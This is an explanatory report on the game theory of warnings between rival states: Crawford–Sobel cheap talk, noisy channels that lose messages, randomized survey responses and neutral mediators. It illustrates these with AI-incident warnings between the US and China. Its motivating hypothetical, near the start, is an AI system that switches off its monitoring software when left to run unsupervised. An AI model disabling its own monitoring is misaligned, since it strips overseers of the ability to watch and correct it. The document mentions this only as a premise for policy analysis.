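# Neutral mediators and deliberate noise in warnings between rival states

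## Why a warning from a rival carries little information

Rival countries still have reasons to share bad news. A fault in a reactor, or in a widely copied AI system, can hurt a rival first and then, through the rival, the country that found it. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have worked since the early 1980s on how much of such news can get across when the two sides want different things. Direct talk, in which the listener gets exactly what the speaker sent, often conveys little. Sometimes more gets across when a neutral third party blurs the messages by a rule announced in advance, or when the channel occasionally loses or alters them.

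Suppose engineers in one country find that a leading AI system sometimes switches off its monitoring software when left to run for days without supervision. Laboratories in a rival country are building similar systems. The first country's government wants the rival to take precautions, since an AI accident there could also cause harm at home. But the finding also describes a weakness that the rival could exploit in systems already running in the first country. The government must therefore decide how much to disclose. The rival understands this dilemma, so it must decide how much of the warning to believe.

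The government with the finding is the sender, and the rival, which hears a message and chooses a response, is the receiver. The sender knows how severe the situation is, and the receiver does not. Severity, written θ, is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A message that is free to send, cannot be checked and binds nobody is cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996) caution in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still have consequences, because the receiver acts on them and makes mistakes when misinformed. When the two sides' interests overlap enough, those mistakes also hurt the sender, which is the sender's only reason to tell the truth.

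How much information a warning carries depends on the bias, b, which is the distance between the response the sender wants and the response the receiver wants, given the same facts. To predict what the two will do, economists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own while the other keeps its strategy. In some equilibria, the sender sends the same message in every situation, which is called pooling, and the receiver learns nothing. In others, the sender sends different messages in different situations, which is called separation. Much of what follows concerns cases in between, where the sender groups some situations together and distinguishes others.

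Events in September 2026 gave a public, if imperfect, example of a receiver looking for the sender's motive. The head of the American AI company Anthropic argued both for a global slowdown in AI development and for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. China's foreign ministry objected, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Two days later Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited experts who saw the aim of containing China behind both sides of the American debate about slowing down. Beijing was not denying that AI is dangerous, since China's minister of state security published an essay that same month naming six principal risks (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

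Suspicion is probably only part of the explanation. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) traces the scepticism partly to Chinese confidence in strict government control, which is a disagreement about the danger itself. A company head's public plea that comes with a policy demand also differs from a government's private report of a particular failure. The two governments agreed that month to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but a new channel does not by itself give either side a better reason to believe the warnings sent through it.

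### How coarse a message has to be

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, which economists usually call the Crawford–Sobel model. In its most common version, severity θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses a response a, a number that can represent how far it holds back its own AI programme, from 0 (carrying on as before) to 1 (stopping). The receiver's ideal response equals the severity, and it loses (a − θ)², so doubling the miss quadruples the loss. The sender's ideal response is θ + b, and it loses (a − θ − b)². Both sides know b and both formulas, but only the sender knows θ.

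If b = 0.1 and the receiver believed every number it heard, a sender facing severity 0.5 would report 0.6 and get exactly the response it wants. The receiver could subtract 0.1 from every report, but then the sender would add 0.2, and it could offset any other fixed discount in the same way. Farrell and Rabin trace the problem to the assumption that a meaningful message must be precise. If the receiver only ever draws one of a few rough conclusions, even the smallest exaggeration available may be too large to benefit the sender.

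*Lecture 4*, Wolitzky's (2024) notes on cheap talk for a course at MIT, gives a small example of this. Severity can take only four values, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the bias is 3/16. If the receiver believed every report, a sender at 0 would claim 1/4, because the response would then be 1/16 above what the sender wants, while honesty would leave it 3/16 below. With a bias below 1/8, claiming the next value would overshoot by more than honesty falls short, so the sender would tell the truth. But the severity of real dangers is seldom limited to four values. As the steps between possible severities get smaller, the sender can again gain from a small exaggeration, and full honesty breaks down.

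If the two governments agree on a scale of rough grades, the sender still exaggerates, but its warnings carry some information. Suppose they agree to use "minor" for severities below 0.5 and "serious" for those above, with b still at 0.1. A receiver that believes the words responds with 0.25 to the first and 0.75 to the second, the middle of each range. A sender at 0.45 wants a response of 0.55, which is nearer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it reports a serious danger. So does every other sender above 0.4. Once the receiver learns this, it responds with 0.2 and 0.7, and then every sender above 0.35 reports a serious danger. The dividing line keeps falling, by half as much each time, and settles at 0.3. The responses are then 0.15 and 0.65, and a sender exactly on the line wants 0.4, which is halfway between them. Neither side can gain by changing what it does, so this is an equilibrium.

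The same reasoning works for any number of messages. Let t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1 be the dividing lines. The receiver answers each message with the midpoint of its interval. A sender exactly on the line tᵢ must find the responses on either side equally good, which means that its ideal response lies halfway between them:

tᵢ + b = ½ [ (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

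tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N messages are possible only when b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). The bias must be below 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four.

At b = 0.1 the limit is two messages, with intervals of length 0.3 and 0.7. The receiver's average squared error inside an interval is the square of the interval's length divided by 12, and the probability that severity falls in an interval equals its length, so the average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without any messages, the receiver would always choose 0.5 and lose an average of 1/12, or about 0.083. It would lose nothing if the sender were fully honest. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for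 Strategic Advice*, give the loss for any number of messages N as 1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3. The first term is the loss from N equal intervals. The second is the loss added because the bias makes the intervals unequal, and at b = 0.1 it makes up about a third of the total.

With these formulas one can work out the most informative equilibrium at other biases:

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Interval lengths, from least to most severe | Receiver's average loss |
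|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 0.083 |

In the last row, where b is 1/4 or more, a single round of talk conveys nothing, although several rounds can sometimes do better. If a dividing line at t separates senders of the weaker message from senders of the stronger one, the two responses are t/2 and (1 + t)/2, and the point halfway between them is t/2 + 1/4. A sender on the line wants t + b, which is above the halfway point for any t above zero. That sender therefore strictly prefers the stronger response, as do senders a little below the line. They switch to the stronger message, which moves the line down, and this repeats until nobody sends the weaker one.

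No cleverer code could escape these limits in a single round. Wolitzky's notes set out the argument. If a sender facing a situation of some severity is indifferent between two responses, every sender in a worse situation prefers the stronger response and every sender in a milder one prefers the weaker. The situations that lead to a given response therefore form an unbroken interval. Neighbouring responses must also be a minimum distance apart (2b in this version), which limits their number. Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria of this kind exist for a much wider class of preferences. Their theorem was right, but the proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

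On average, vagueness hurts the sender as well as the receiver. Before the sender learns the severity, its expected loss is the receiver's plus b². With b = 0.1, the sender's expected loss is 0.093 without talk, 0.041 with two messages and 0.010 under full honesty. Both sides would be better off if the receiver could believe everything the sender said, but it can't, because once the sender knows the severity, it always has a reason to exaggerate a little.

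The table also shows the best case. There is always an equilibrium in which messages are unrelated to the facts and the receiver ignores them, which Wolitzky and others call babbling. A sender who is ignored has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the receiver then has no reason to listen. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd among people who share a language and some interests, since listeners usually start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Jain and Roy expect the most informative equilibrium because both sides prefer it, but they concede that babbling cannot be ruled out. Babbling seems much less absurd between governments that have long dismissed each other's statements than between an employer and a job applicant, Farrell and Rabin's example.

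### Exaggerating a danger, playing down an accident

So far the sender has wanted the rival to overreact, as a government might if it hopes to slow its rival down. The experts in the Global Times article ascribed this motive to the Americans. A government whose own laboratory has had an accident tends to want the rival to think the accident was minor. Admitting how bad it was would show the rival where the government is weak, and perhaps invite demands for inspection. Examples of this second motive are harder to collect, since a government that succeeds in playing down an accident leaves little evidence of having done so.

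In the model, playing down an accident is a negative bias, which reverses the intervals. At b = −0.1, the dividing line is at 0.7. The receiver responds with 0.35 to a reassuring message, which covers everything from no accident to a fairly severe one, and with 0.85 to an admission. Because an admission covers only the range from 0.7 to 1, a government known to minimise is most informative when it admits to something bad.

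The reverse is true of a government known to exaggerate, and this is worse for warnings because its messages are vaguest about severe dangers, where precision would be most useful. Wolitzky remarks that a sender with an upward bias can credibly "confess" that there is nothing to worry about, since no one who wanted a strong response would pretend that. But the receiver cannot tell from an alarm how severe the danger is. At b = 0.1, dangers of severity 0.35 and 0.95 produce the same message and get the same response of 0.65, which is too strong for the first and much too weak for the second.

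A receiver can do better when it does not know which way the sender is biased. Suppose the bias is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, only the sender knows which, and there are again two messages. A sender who exaggerates uses the stronger message from 0.4 upwards, and one who minimises uses it from 0.6 upwards. The receiver responds to the weaker message with 0.26 and to the stronger with 0.74. Its average loss is about 0.026, against 0.031 when it knows the direction, because the two distortions partly cancel. Jain and Roy cite earlier papers in which a receiver also gains when the sender's bias stays hidden. However, rivals will seldom be this uncertain about each other, because the occasion usually reveals the direction of the bias. A state that calls for others to slow down will be suspected of exaggerating, and one that reports its own accident will be suspected of minimising.

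### Why a sender cannot choose to be vague at random

A sender that fears being too exact cannot solve this by blurring its own messages. It could roll a die to decide when to mislead, telling the truth most of the time, so that the receiver learns something but is never sure. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024), an encyclopedia entry on the subject, works through an example of why this fails. The example is abstract but fits the case of the AI flaw. Suppose the flaw is equally likely to be in either of two systems, and the receiver decides how to divide its precautions between them. The sender wants the faulty system protected but does not want the receiver to know for certain which one it is. Each cell of the table gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's, and higher is better.

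| Receiver's precautions | Flaw in the first system | Flaw in the second system |
|---|---|---|
| All on the first | 0, 10 | 1, 0 |
| Mostly on the first | 5, 9 | 3, 4 |
| Spread evenly | 2, 7 | 2, 7 |
| Mostly on the second | 3, 4 | 5, 9 |
| All on the second | 1, 0 | 0, 10 |

Without talk, the receiver spreads its precautions evenly, and the sender gets 2 and the receiver 7. If the sender were honest and the receiver believed it, the receiver would put all its precautions on the right system and the sender would get 0, so the sender would rather lie and get 1. If the sender instead names the right system with probability 2/3 and the wrong one with probability 1/3, the receiver does best by putting most of its precautions on the system it hears named. On average the sender then gets about 4.3 and the receiver about 7.3, so both do better than without talk.

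The arrangement fails when the sender has to roll the die. Given how the receiver responds, a sender that knows the flaw is in the first system gets 5 by naming the first and 3 by naming the second, so it has no reason ever to name the second. The receiver cannot see the die but can work this out, so it concludes that the message is always true and puts all its precautions on the system named. The sender then gets 0 and wants to lie again.

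Some randomness can survive. The game above has an equilibrium in which the sender names the right system four times in five. The receiver puts everything on the named system two times in three, which leaves the sender indifferent between its two messages. But the sender averages only about 1.7, less than it would get by saying nothing. The Crawford–Sobel model leaves even less room for randomness. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that in equilibrium a sender at almost any severity brings about just one response, because it strictly prefers that response to the others available. Only a sender whose severity falls exactly on a dividing line would be willing to randomize.

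The sender cannot commit, that is, bind itself to follow an announced rule even when breaking it would look better in the case at hand. A government could publish a rule under which it names the right system two times in three, but once it learns where the flaw is, nothing makes it keep to the rule, and its rival cannot tell whether it did. Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) note in a footnote to *Mediated Talk*, a laboratory study with the same main title as the encyclopedia entry, that a sender could in principle garble its own messages but will typically not want to carry out the randomisation.

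Neither government can easily change what it wants, and neither can watch the other decide, but the channel they communicate through is easier to change. The question is whether changing the channel alone can help them convey more of the truth while their goals stay the same.

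## How a channel that loses messages can carry more information

In the textbook example, from 1991, the American game theorist Roger Myerson used a carrier pigeon to show that two parties can tell each other more when some messages fail to arrive. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007), a blog post about the example, gives the payoffs. Two situations, A and B, are equally likely, and only the sender knows which one holds. The receiver can choose X, Y or Z. In A, X is best for both sides, giving the sender 2 and the receiver 3. In B, Z is best for the receiver, giving it 3 and the sender 0. Y is a compromise that gives the receiver 2 in either situation, and gives the sender 0 in A and 2 in B.

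If every message arrives, talking is useless. If B is true, the sender would get 0 by admitting it, but could get 1 by claiming A and leading the receiver to choose X. The receiver therefore cannot believe a claim of A, so it chooses Y whatever it hears. On average, the sender gets 1 and the receiver gets 2.

Now suppose the sender can communicate only by pigeon, and half of all pigeons die on the way. The sender releases the pigeon in A and keeps it at home in B. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows the situation is A and chooses X. If no pigeon arrives, B is only twice as likely as A, so Y is still as good for the receiver as Z. A sender in B gets 2 by keeping the pigeon at home and would average 1.5 by releasing it, so it has no reason to deceive. The average payoffs rise to 1.5 for the sender and 2.25 for the receiver.

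The idea predates the pigeon example. Myerson (1987), in *Incentive Constraints and Optimal Communication Systems*, analysed an example, which he credited to Joseph Farrell, where nothing of substance gets across without some noise, meaning a chance, fixed in advance and known to both sides, that a message is lost or replaced. In 1985, the French game theorist Françoise Forges ended a paper called *Correlated equilibria in a class of repeated games with incomplete information* with a numerical example of the same kind. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, recalls that a noisy channel in her example makes possible an outcome that the two sides could never reach by talking directly, however many rounds they talked. Her work built on reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote in the 1960s for the American disarmament agency. One of the reports' main themes was that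 American forces would give their information away by acting on it.

### A warning that sometimes goes missing

Blume and colleagues used a simple game of this type in their laboratory study, and its payoffs also fit a warning between rivals. The study labels the situations and responses only with letters, so the following story is added here. A government has found a serious fault in an AI system. Half of such faults are shared dangers, also present in the rival's systems, and half are private setbacks that affect only the government's own. The rival can join in precautions, exploit the other side's difficulty, or carry on as before. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

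| Receiver's response | Shared danger | Private setback |
|---|---|---|
| Joins in precautions | 110, 120 | 80, 0 |
| Exploits | 10, 0 | 10, 120 |
| Carries on | 60, 100 | 130, 90 |

A receiver that knows nothing carries on, because doing so gives it an average payoff of 95, compared with 60 for either of the other responses. The sender also averages 95. Both would gain if the sender could credibly announce a shared danger, since the sender would get 110 instead of 60 and the receiver 120 instead of 100.

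With direct talk, the sender cannot make that announcement credible. Suppose it warns of shared dangers and keeps quiet about setbacks. Silence then reveals a setback, because a sender with a shared danger would have spoken. The receiver exploits the setback, and the sender gets 10. A sender with a setback would get 80 by raising the alarm instead, so it does. Warnings now come in both situations and convey no information, so the receiver goes back to carrying on. Blume and colleagues prove that direct talk has no other equilibrium outcome. A sender facing a shared danger always prefers the message more likely to bring about joint precautions, so only a sender with a setback would send the other message, which would therefore reveal the setback.

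Losing half the warnings provides that cover. An honest sender still warns only of shared dangers, but the receiver now hears nothing after every private setback and half of all shared dangers, so the probability of a shared danger after silence is one third. If the receiver exploits, it gets 120 two times in three and nothing otherwise, an average of 80. It averages 93.3 by carrying on, so it does that instead. A sender with a setback gets 130 by staying silent and would average 105 by raising a false alarm. A sender with a shared danger averages 85 by warning, against 60 for silence. The sender therefore does best by being honest in both situations. Its average rises from 95 to 107.5, and the receiver's rises from 95 to 100.

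The least noise that works follows from what the receiver stands to gain and lose by exploiting a silence. In a private setback, exploiting gives it 30 more than carrying on (120 against 90). In a shared danger, exploiting costs it 100 (0 against 100). If the channel loses a share ε of the warnings, there are ε silent shared dangers for every private setback. Carrying on is at least as good as exploiting when

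100ε ≥ 30, so ε ≥ 0.3

Below a loss rate of 30%, the receiver exploits silence and full honesty breaks down. Between 25% and 30% there is still a partly honest equilibrium, in which a sender with a setback sometimes raises a false alarm, but that sender does worse on average than it would with no talk. Above 30%, further losses only lower both sides' averages, which are 120 − 25ε for the sender and 105 − 10ε for the receiver, where ε is the loss rate. At exactly 30% they get 112.5 and 102, the most this channel can give them. Blume and colleagues used a loss rate of 50% in their experiment because at 30% the receiver is indifferent between carrying on and exploiting silence, and they wanted their subjects to have a clear incentive.

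The threshold is a ratio, so it changes with the stakes. If the receiver lost 300 instead of 100 by mistakenly exploiting a shared danger, dropping one warning in ten would be enough. If it gained more than 100 by exploiting a setback, no rate of dropped warnings would work, because it would exploit even without any information. Noise can protect a sender only from a rival that would hesitate to take advantage when unsure of the facts.

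The loss rate must also apply to the warning as a whole, not to each attempt to send it. With a 50% loss rate, a sender that can release two pigeons loses both only a quarter of the time, which is below the threshold. A sender with a shared danger would always want to release the second pigeon, and the receiver, knowing this, would treat silence as a confession again. The same happens if the sender notices that its rival has taken no precautions, concludes that the warning was lost and telephones instead. The channel therefore has to be the only one available for this kind of news, at least until the receiver has made its choice, but governments have many other ways to talk.

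### Noise when severity is a matter of degree

Most dangers vary in severity, as in the Crawford–Sobel model. In that model, a single round of direct talk conveys nothing when the sender's bias is b = 1/4. *Noisy talk*, by Blume and colleagues, shows that some noise makes the talk informative again.

Suppose there are two messages, mild and strong, and the channel replaces one strong message in ten with a mild one. Senders with a severity above 1/6 send the strong message and the rest send the mild one. A receiver that gets the strong message knows that severity lies between 1/6 and 1, and responds with the midpoint, 7/12. A mild message can mean two things. With probability 1/6 severity is below the line and the sender really did send "mild", in which case the average severity is 1/12. With probability 1/12 (a tenth of 5/6) it is a strong message that the channel replaced, and the average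 severity is 7/12. The receiver's best response weighs the two:

(1/6 × 1/12 + 1/12 × 7/12) ÷ (1/6 + 1/12) = 1/4

A sender on the line at 1/6 wants a response of 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, which is halfway between 1/4 and 7/12. Senders below the line prefer the mild message and those above it prefer the strong one, so this is an equilibrium. The receiver's average loss falls by a quarter, from 1/12 to 1/16. The sender's average loss falls by the same absolute amount, 1/48.

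Noise here destroys information, since some strong messages never arrive and the receiver cannot tell which mild messages to trust, but it also makes senders more candid. Without noise, the receiver would believe a mild message and respond with 1/12, far too little for a sender at 1/6 that wants 5/12. With noise, a mild message may mean that a strong one was lost, so the receiver responds with 1/4. This stronger response gives senders with little to report less reason to exaggerate.

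If senders divided at 1/6 and every message arrived, the average loss would be about 0.049, compared with 0.083 without talk, so candour reduces the loss by about 0.035. Losing a tenth of the strong messages adds back about 0.014, which leaves a net gain of about 0.021. About two thirds of the added loss comes from the lost alarms themselves, and the other third comes from genuine mild messages, to which the receiver now responds too strongly. The gain from candour is larger than the added loss because a little noise greatly changes the response to mild messages. The channel loses an alarm on only one occasion in twelve, but lost alarms make up a third of the mild messages that the receiver gets, which triples its response to them. The stronger response also keeps the dividing line from sliding to zero, as it does in direct talk. If the line came close to zero, nearly every mild message would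 be a lost alarm and the receiver would respond to it with almost 1/2. A sender near zero wants only 1/4, so it would prefer that response to anything stronger, and the line would move back up. The same argument works for any bias below 1/2, twice the limit for a single round of direct talk.

When the bias is small, direct talk works fairly well and noise adds little. At b = 0.1, losing one warning in 126 allows three messages instead of two, with dividing lines at 0.04 and 0.32, but the average loss only falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Blume and colleagues derive a formula for the best rate of losing messages, at which the average loss is b(1 − b)/3. The results for several biases are as follows.

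| Bias b | Average loss, direct talk | Average loss, best noise | Share of warnings to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 10% |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 20% |
| 0.50 or more | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | none |

A "warning" in the last column is any message stronger than the mildest. The bias in the first row is one of the isolated values (1/8, 1/18, 1/32, 1/50 and so on) at which noise cannot improve on direct talk. The gains are largest around b = 1/4, where the two sides disagree too much for direct talk to work but still have a good deal in common. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that no neutral go-between could do better than the results in the third column. When the parties have identical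 interests (b = 0), noise only does harm, and losing a tenth of all messages would raise the average loss from 0 to 1/120.

These results hold only if the channel does not turn mild messages into strong ones. If faults could produce any message at random, the receiver would discount an alarm because it might be an accident. *Noisy talk* avoids this problem with a large vocabulary in which nearly every word means "mild" and each stronger warning has only one word, so random garbling almost never produces a warning. A long code phrase agreed in advance would serve the same purpose. The scheme still works when error rates differ between words, as long as a few words have roughly the right rate, because senders can use those for warnings and let all the others mean "mild".

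A harder condition to meet is that both sides must expect the channel to work. An equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message exists however much noise is added, and the continuous model usually has a range of informative equilibria besides the best one. When half the warnings are lost, the two-situation game has only two possible outcomes, honest warnings or none, and the honest one leaves the sender at least as well off in both situations, which makes it easier to expect. Two governments setting up a channel would know much less about each other's payoffs than the players in either model, so they could easily choose a loss rate too low to protect the sender or so high that it loses warnings unnecessarily.

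### Lost alarms and false alarms

A government that plays down its own accidents has a negative bias, and the results follow from reversing the severity scale. At b = −1/4, the sender reassures its rival when severity is below 5/6 and admits to a serious accident above that. The channel must now replace one reassurance in ten with an admission. The receiver responds to a reassurance with 5/12 and to an admission with 3/4. When severity is 5/6, the sender wants a response of 7/12, halfway between the two. The average loss again falls from 1/12 to 1/16.

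The noise here consists of false alarms, which help by making admissions less damaging. If every admission were genuine, the receiver would respond with 11/12 and the government would rather keep quiet. When the channel itself generates a third of the admissions that arrive, the receiver responds less strongly, and a government that has had a very bad accident can tolerate that response. The government can also hint that its own admission was a false alarm.

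The wrong kind of noise can make a channel carry less information. At b = 0.1, losing a tenth of the alarms moves the dividing line between two messages up from 0.30 to 0.37, but turning a tenth of the mild messages into false alarms moves it down to 0.28. At b = 1/4, an exaggerating sender can convey nothing through a channel with false alarms, just as in direct talk. Whoever sets up the channel therefore has to know which way the sender wants to mislead. A body that receives both warnings about other countries' systems and reports of accidents at home would need a separate rule for each.

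Both kinds of noise reduce the average loss equally, but the average is a poor guide when the worst outcomes are catastrophic. Suppose disaster follows whenever the receiver's response falls short of the severity by more than 1/2. A receiver that hears nothing and always chooses 1/2 never falls that far short. With lost alarms at b = 1/4, the receiver lowers its response to 1/4 after a mild message, so disaster follows whenever severity is above 3/4 and the alarm is lost. The channel therefore reduces the average loss by a quarter but raises the probability of disaster from zero to 1/4 × 1/10, or one in forty.

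This does not happen in the two-situation game, where the receiver responds to silence by carrying on as it would have with no channel. A lost warning therefore leaves it no worse off than if there were no channel. Lost alarms become dangerous when the receiver treats silence as a reason to do less than it otherwise would.

A receiver that fears disaster also need not relax so far. If it refuses to accept any chance of falling short by more than 1/2, it has to choose at least 1/2 after a mild message, because that message might be a lost alarm about the worst danger. If it chooses exactly 1/2, the dividing line settles at 1/3 and the response to an alarm is 2/3. If losses are very rare, the average loss is about 0.065, only slightly above the 0.0625 of the best channel, and the disaster cannot occur. This arrangement still needs noise, because if every alarm arrived, a mild message would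 guarantee that severity was low, the receiver would relax, and senders would start to exaggerate again. Blume and colleagues point out more generally that the more a receiver fears large errors, the more it moves its responses towards the middle, which gives senders less to gain by exaggerating. They add that noise can help even when a miss twice as large is only twice as bad.

False alarms shift errors towards overreaction. With b = −1/4 and one reassurance in ten replaced, the receiver never falls short by more than 5/12, which is better than it would do without communication. Its worst errors are now responses that are too strong. One time in forty, it responds with 3/4 to something less severe than 1/4. If the response is to hold back its own AI programme, the result is a needless and expensive pause, which is a reasonable trade for fewer disasters. But if a strong response means raising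 military alert levels or disabling the other country's systems, a false alarm could start the very crisis that the channel was meant to prevent. A designer worried about catastrophe therefore has to ask first whether too weak or too strong a response would be worse. The sender's bias may call for the more dangerous kind of noise.

The noisy channel also leaves some senders worse off, even though it helps both sides on average. At b = 1/4, a sender facing a severity of 0.25 wants a response of exactly 0.5, which is what an uninformed receiver chooses. The noisy channel produces a response of 7/12 most of the time and 1/4 otherwise. Both governments would agree to the channel before either knew the facts, but a government that already knew it faced a moderate danger would prefer to have no channel.

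### How noise differs from vagueness, delay and secrecy

The literature uses "noise" in more than one sense. Sobel and Crawford say that a sender that reports only a range of severities "introduces noise into his signal", which this report calls vagueness. Vagueness involves no chance, and the sender can still move the line between one word and the next, so the line has to be one it would choose anyway. Noise here means that the channel may lose a message by chance, so the sender chooses what to send but can't control whether it arrives.

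Delay protects the sender for a while. If every warning arrives a month late, the receiver learns nothing from the first month of silence, but after that can again infer weakness from it. A delay of random length can work like noise for decisions that the receiver must make before the message is due. It doesn't protect a sender whose weakness will still be there to exploit next year, because the receiver can wait.

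The rule for losing messages must be open to both sides, because a receiver that exploits silence will go on doing so unless it knows that silence may hide a lost warning, and how often. But neither side may learn whether a particular warning was lost. A receiver that knew would stop doubting the silence, and a sender that knew would try again. This secrecy makes the channel hard to check, since neither side can tell from a single silence whether anyone followed the rule.

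### Randomized answers in surveys

Survey researchers arrived at the same idea two decades before Forges's example. People asked whether they take drugs or cheat on their taxes often refuse to answer or lie. In 1965 the economist Stanley Warner proposed, in *Randomized Response*, letting chance obscure each answer. Blume and colleagues describe a version in which the respondent rolls a die in private. If it lands on 1, 2, 3 or 4, they answer "Do you have this trait?", and if it lands on 5 or 6, they answer whether they are free of it. The interviewer hears only "yes" or "no".

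Suppose 20% of people have the trait and everyone follows the instructions. Then 40% of people will say "yes", made up of two thirds of those with the trait and one third of those without it. Someone who says "yes" has only a one-in-three chance of having the trait, so the answer is not a confession. The researcher can still calculate the share of people with the trait, which is 3λ − 1 if a share λ says "yes". With λ = 0.4, this gives 0.2.

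Some surveys in effect use deliberate false alarms. *Randomized response*, a page by the German bioethics centre DRZE, describes a doping survey in which participants whose mothers were born between January and April had to say "yes" whatever the truth. The researchers did not know the mothers' birthdays, but about a third of births fall in those months, so they could subtract the forced answers from the total. An athlete's "yes" could have been a forced answer, just as a government's admission could have been generated by the channel.

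The comparison with warnings is limited because a pollster studying a population can average out the noise over thousands of answers, while a government wants to know about the one fault its rival has just found and has nothing to average over. Even in surveys, *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications of the method fifty years after Warner's paper.

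Survey respondents also roll the die themselves, and nobody can check that they obey it. According to Blume and colleagues, the economist Lars Ljungqvist showed in 1993 that the method can work if people get some satisfaction from telling the truth and the noise reduces the harm of an honest answer enough for that satisfaction to outweigh it. Such satisfaction is unlikely to sway a government deciding whether to reveal a weakness to a rival. If the government rolled the die itself, it would ignore any result it did not like, so someone else has to roll it.

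## What a neutral mediator can add, and when it adds nothing

A third party can add the random noise if both governments let it. In game theory, a mediator hears the sender's report in private and passes on a message or advice by a rule it has announced, but it cannot enforce anything. Suppose the sender's bias is b = 0.2. If the sender reports a severity of 0.2 or less, the mediator advises a response of 0.2. If the sender reports anything higher, the mediator advises 0.6 with probability 15/16 and 0.2 otherwise. It never tells either side which warnings it has toned down.

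The rule must meet two conditions. The truth-telling condition is that the sender does at least as well by reporting honestly as by any lie. A sender at 0.3 wants a response of 0.5. If it reports honestly, it usually gets 0.6 and loses 0.015 on average, while understating the danger would get it 0.2 for certain, a loss of 0.09. A sender at 0.1 wants 0.3. Honesty gets it 0.2, a loss of 0.01, while exaggerating would lose it 0.085 on average. The obedience condition is that the receiver wants to follow the mediator's advice. When the mediator advises 0.6, the receiver knows that severity lies between 0.2 and 1, so its best response is 0.6. When the mediator advises 0.2, there is a four in five chance that the sender reported a mild danger (0.1 on average) and a one in five chance that the mediator toned down a serious one (0.6 on average). The overall average is 0.2, so the receiver's best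 response again matches the advice.

For any rule, the conditions are

E[(y − θ − b)² | report θ] ≤ E[(y − θ − b)² | report θ′] for every true θ and every false report θ′

y = E[θ | advice y] for every piece of advice y the mediator gives

where E stands for the average.

Real mediators do far more than this. They hold repeated meetings, circulate drafts and ask follow-up questions. The revelation principle, which Myerson and Forges proved in its general form in the 1980s, lets us ignore all of that when working out what a mediator can achieve. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could instead ask the sender for the severity, work out what a sender facing that severity would have said at each meeting and how the receiver would have responded at the end, and advise that response. If the sender could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained in the original procedure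 by acting as if the severity were different, and in an equilibrium it can't. For the same reason, the receiver can't gain by ignoring the advice. So one honest report followed by one piece of advice the receiver is willing to follow can reproduce the outcome of any procedure. Long conversations and noisy channels are also procedures, so they can't do better than the best mediator. As with a noisy channel, though, a receiver that expects nothing useful can still ignore the advice.

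### Why the mediator has to randomize

A relay passes on every report unchanged. A censor withholds reports or merges them by a fixed rule, for instance by passing on only those above 0.5. Goltsman and colleagues point out that neither is of any use when only one side has private information, because the sender could do the same job itself. It knows exactly what the receiver will hear after each report, so choosing a report amounts to choosing what the receiver hears, as in direct talk. (When both sides hold secrets, a censor can be useful, because it can make what one side hears depend on what the other reported.)

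At b = 0.2, the mediator's only contribution is to tone down one warning in sixteen. If it stopped, the receiver would respond to a mild report with 0.1 instead of 0.2, senders near the dividing line would exaggerate, and the line would fall to 0.1, the same place as under direct talk.

### The most a mediator can achieve

For biases b up to 1/2, the receiver's average loss with the best noisy channel is b(1 − b)/3. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediator can do better, using only the two conditions.

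Under the obedience condition, each piece of advice equals the average severity of the cases in which it is given. The receiver's average loss is therefore 1/12 − v, where 1/12 is the variance of severity and v is the variance of the advice. If the mediator always gave the same advice, v would be 0 and the receiver would learn nothing from it.

The truth-telling condition ties together the losses of senders at different severities. If severity rises slightly, the sender could keep making the same report, so its loss changes at the rate 2(θ + b − m(θ)), where m(θ) is the average advice after a report of θ. Let S₀ be the loss of a sender at severity zero. Adding up the changes from zero upwards and averaging over all severities gives the sender an average loss of S₀ + b − 1/6 + 2v. This average must also equal the receiver's loss plus b², as it does in direct talk. Setting the two equal and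 solving for v gives

receiver's average loss = [b(1 − b) + S₀] / 3

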